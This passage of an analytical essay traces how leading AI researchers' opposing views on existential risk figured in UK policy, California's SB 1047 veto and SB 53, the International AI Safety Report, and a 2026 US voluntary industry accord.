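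LeCun was far from the only source of that accusation. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, told the committee that large AI companies should not be allowed to form a government-protected cartel because of speculative risks. The committee also quoted the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, on the danger that companies would distract policymakers "with far-off, improbable risks". The committee's chair, Tina Stowell, later spoke of "far-off and improbable risks" in remarks recorded by Whittaker in *Large language models and generative AI*. The resemblance may be accidental, but if she borrowed the phrase, it came from the institute rather than LeCun.

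The committee doubted that AI would cause extinction but still wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk models, because it thought relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms was naive. It also asked the AI Safety Institute to set out how AI might cause a catastrophe, which it defined as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage. The House of Lords' official record of its November 2024 debate on the report, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, shows that one peer objected that only seven of the report's 259 paragraphs were about existential risk.

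Britain passed no law on the most advanced models in either year. The new government kept the institute and in 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute. The dissent may have encouraged this shift away from talk of existential risk, but ministers also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. The previous government had described its approach to regulation as "pro-innovation" in March 2023, before the laureates' public dispute.

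### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed a bill, SB 1047, that divided the eminent researchers more clearly than Bletchley had. The June version, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

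A legislator could support all this without believing that AI might kill everyone, but the committee's analysis puts extinction first. It begins with a public letter from current and former employees of AI companies, which Hinton, Bengio and Russell had endorsed. It then uses the letter's wording to describe the bill's purpose as guarding against people losing control of autonomous AI, "potentially resulting in human extinction".

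Hinton, Bengio and Russell also supported the bill directly, joining the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig in a letter to the state's leaders on 7 August. They called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). They wrote that removing its basic measures would be a "historic mistake", TIME reported. Senator Wiener's office advertised the support of Hinton and Bengio, describing them as "Godfathers of AI" and the two most cited AI researchers of all time.

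LeCun, Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill. Fortune (2024) listed them alongside Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator, and reported that opponents found the wording too vague. Li, whom the press calls the "godmother of AI", had built ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that Hinton's students used in 2012 to show the power of deep learning. In an August commentary, she argued that the bill's penalties and its restrictions on open-source development would most harm those already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, publicized her argument in *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*.

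The bill's opponents now had a scientist with a title to match "godfather". But Li was not arguing that AI is harmless, and her objection did not depend on whether the chance of extinction was 10% or zero. Bengio (2024) answered her in Fortune on 15 August, expressing enormous respect for her work and calling the bill a "light touch and measured first step". They disagreed about how much the rules would cost and whom they would burden, which their scientific achievements could not settle.

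The same day, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. After legislators amended it, the members wrote again to say that substantial problems remained (House Science Committee Democrats (2024)). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Fortune (2024) described her and her colleagues as siding with the godmother of AI. Fortune also noted a possible personal motive, since Wiener had been eyeing Pelosi's seat and might have to run against her daughter. Pelosi told KQED that her criticism had nothing to do with elections.

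The companies were divided too. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic first said it could not support the bill without amendments, according to KQED, and Elon Musk supported it. In September, employees of several leading laboratories publicly urged the governor to sign it, and Hinton joined their letter, as reported in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

The legislature passed SB 1047 overwhelmingly (Michigan Public (2024)), despite opposition from LeCun, Ng and Li. But Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

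### The veto and the law that followed

Newsom (2024) named no researcher in his veto message. He began by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He mainly criticized the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

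He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

Only part of this resembles the dissenters' case. Ng and LeCun had long argued that governments should regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself, and Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings is similar. But the bill's organized opponents were making the same point. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition of industry groups and think tanks objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Newsom could have got the argument from any of these critics. His point about small models differs from LeCun's position, because it implies that a good law would cover more models, including the kind that startups and universities release openly.

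The best evidence of influence is that Newsom asked Li to help design a replacement on the day of the veto. He also asked Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The California Governor's Office's announcement, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), introduces Li as the "godmother of AI". Fortune (2024) pointed out that she had vocally opposed the bill and that her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

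Li's reputation clearly helped Newsom veto SB 1047, which Hinton and Bengio had endorsed, without seeming to reject science. It is much less clear whether she changed his mind, because the technology industry had lobbied intensely against the bill and members of his own party had asked for the veto. They would still have opposed the bill if Li had supported it, and Newsom could have found another distinguished adviser.

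The advisers published their final report in June 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025). That September, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the bill builds on the advisers' recommendations, and all three welcomed it as a step towards "trust but verify". The state Senate had passed it 37 to 0, whereas one senator had voted against SB 1047 at the same stage.

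| | SB 1047, June 2024 version | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training, with reasonable assurance against critical harm | Large developers must publish one and explain how it uses recognized standards |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down the models they control | Not required |
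| Outside audits | Required from 2028 | Not required |
| Safety incidents | Report to a new state body within 72 hours | Report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected | Protected |

Both bills were meant to prevent catastrophes, but SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. Under SB 53, a company that publishes a poor safety plan may be embarrassed, whereas SB 1047 could have kept its model off the market. The dissenters and their allies can take some credit for this difference, but legislators still took catastrophic risk seriously enough to pass SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traced the new bill back to SB 1047 and the catastrophic harms of which "many experts have warned".

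Hinton, Bengio and Russell also seem to have adapted to the veto. They later endorsed SB 813, another California bill, in a letter published by Fathom. They praised it as evidence-based and able to evolve with the technology, two qualities Newsom had found lacking in SB 1047.

### The report Bengio chairs

Bengio also influenced the Californian debate through the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the report in an analysis, introducing Bengio as one of the godfathers of AI. According to the quoted passage, if governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk.

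LeCun could accept the first half of that passage and Hinton the second. The report has to accommodate both views because Bengio writes it with about a hundred experts, overseen by advisers nominated by some 30 governments, and can't simply insert his own opinion. The first full edition, published in January 2025, reported that expert opinion on loss of control varied greatly. Some experts considered it implausible, others considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. All three laureates could also accept the 2026 edition's conclusion that today's deployed systems can't take control of humanity.

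Bengio's prestige therefore won him an official post, but the first edition presented his view and LeCun's as parts of a range rather than endorsing his. Legislators can quote the severity of the harm to support regulation or the disagreement to oppose it. Still, the range includes loss of control as a subject that governments should study, which LeCun would not have granted in June 2023, when he called the whole notion preposterous.

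### Washington in 2026

By September 2026 the warnings came from company heads as well as laureates. Amodei called on the industry to slow down and Altman agreed, but President Trump did not. Axios reported that he considered a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needed. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police".

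Trump's refusal suited LeCun, who opposes any slowdown, but LeCun probably had little to do with it. Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, 20 months before Amodei's appeal. LeCun's interview with Forlini and his speech in Seoul both came after the accord. He had expressed similar views for years, so officials could have known them, but it is unclear whether any relied on him or another dissenter.

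Some officials made similar arguments. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, as LeCun had accused Amodei two years before. But Sacks is a venture capitalist and may have got the argument from other investors, since Andreessen Horowitz had put it to the House of Lords in 2023. Bessent agreed with LeCun about who was to blame for the attack on Hugging Face, but he also demanded that companies pay for such damage, which does not support leaving them unregulated.

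Huang had a more obvious route to the president than LeCun did. Nvidia signed the accord in the same month that Huang put the risk of extinction by 2030 at zero. But if his opinion counted in the White House, it was presumably because he runs one of the most valuable companies in the world. That would be evidence of the power of business, but it would not help settle whether one scientist's prestige can cancel another's.

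The warnings may have had some effect on the accord. Amodei had asked for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, and the companies agreed to outside auditors, though not to any limit on how fast they develop AI. But the attack on Hugging Face had already given the government a reason to want better checks, and an official could support them while agreeing with LeCun that the affair was a matter of bad security.
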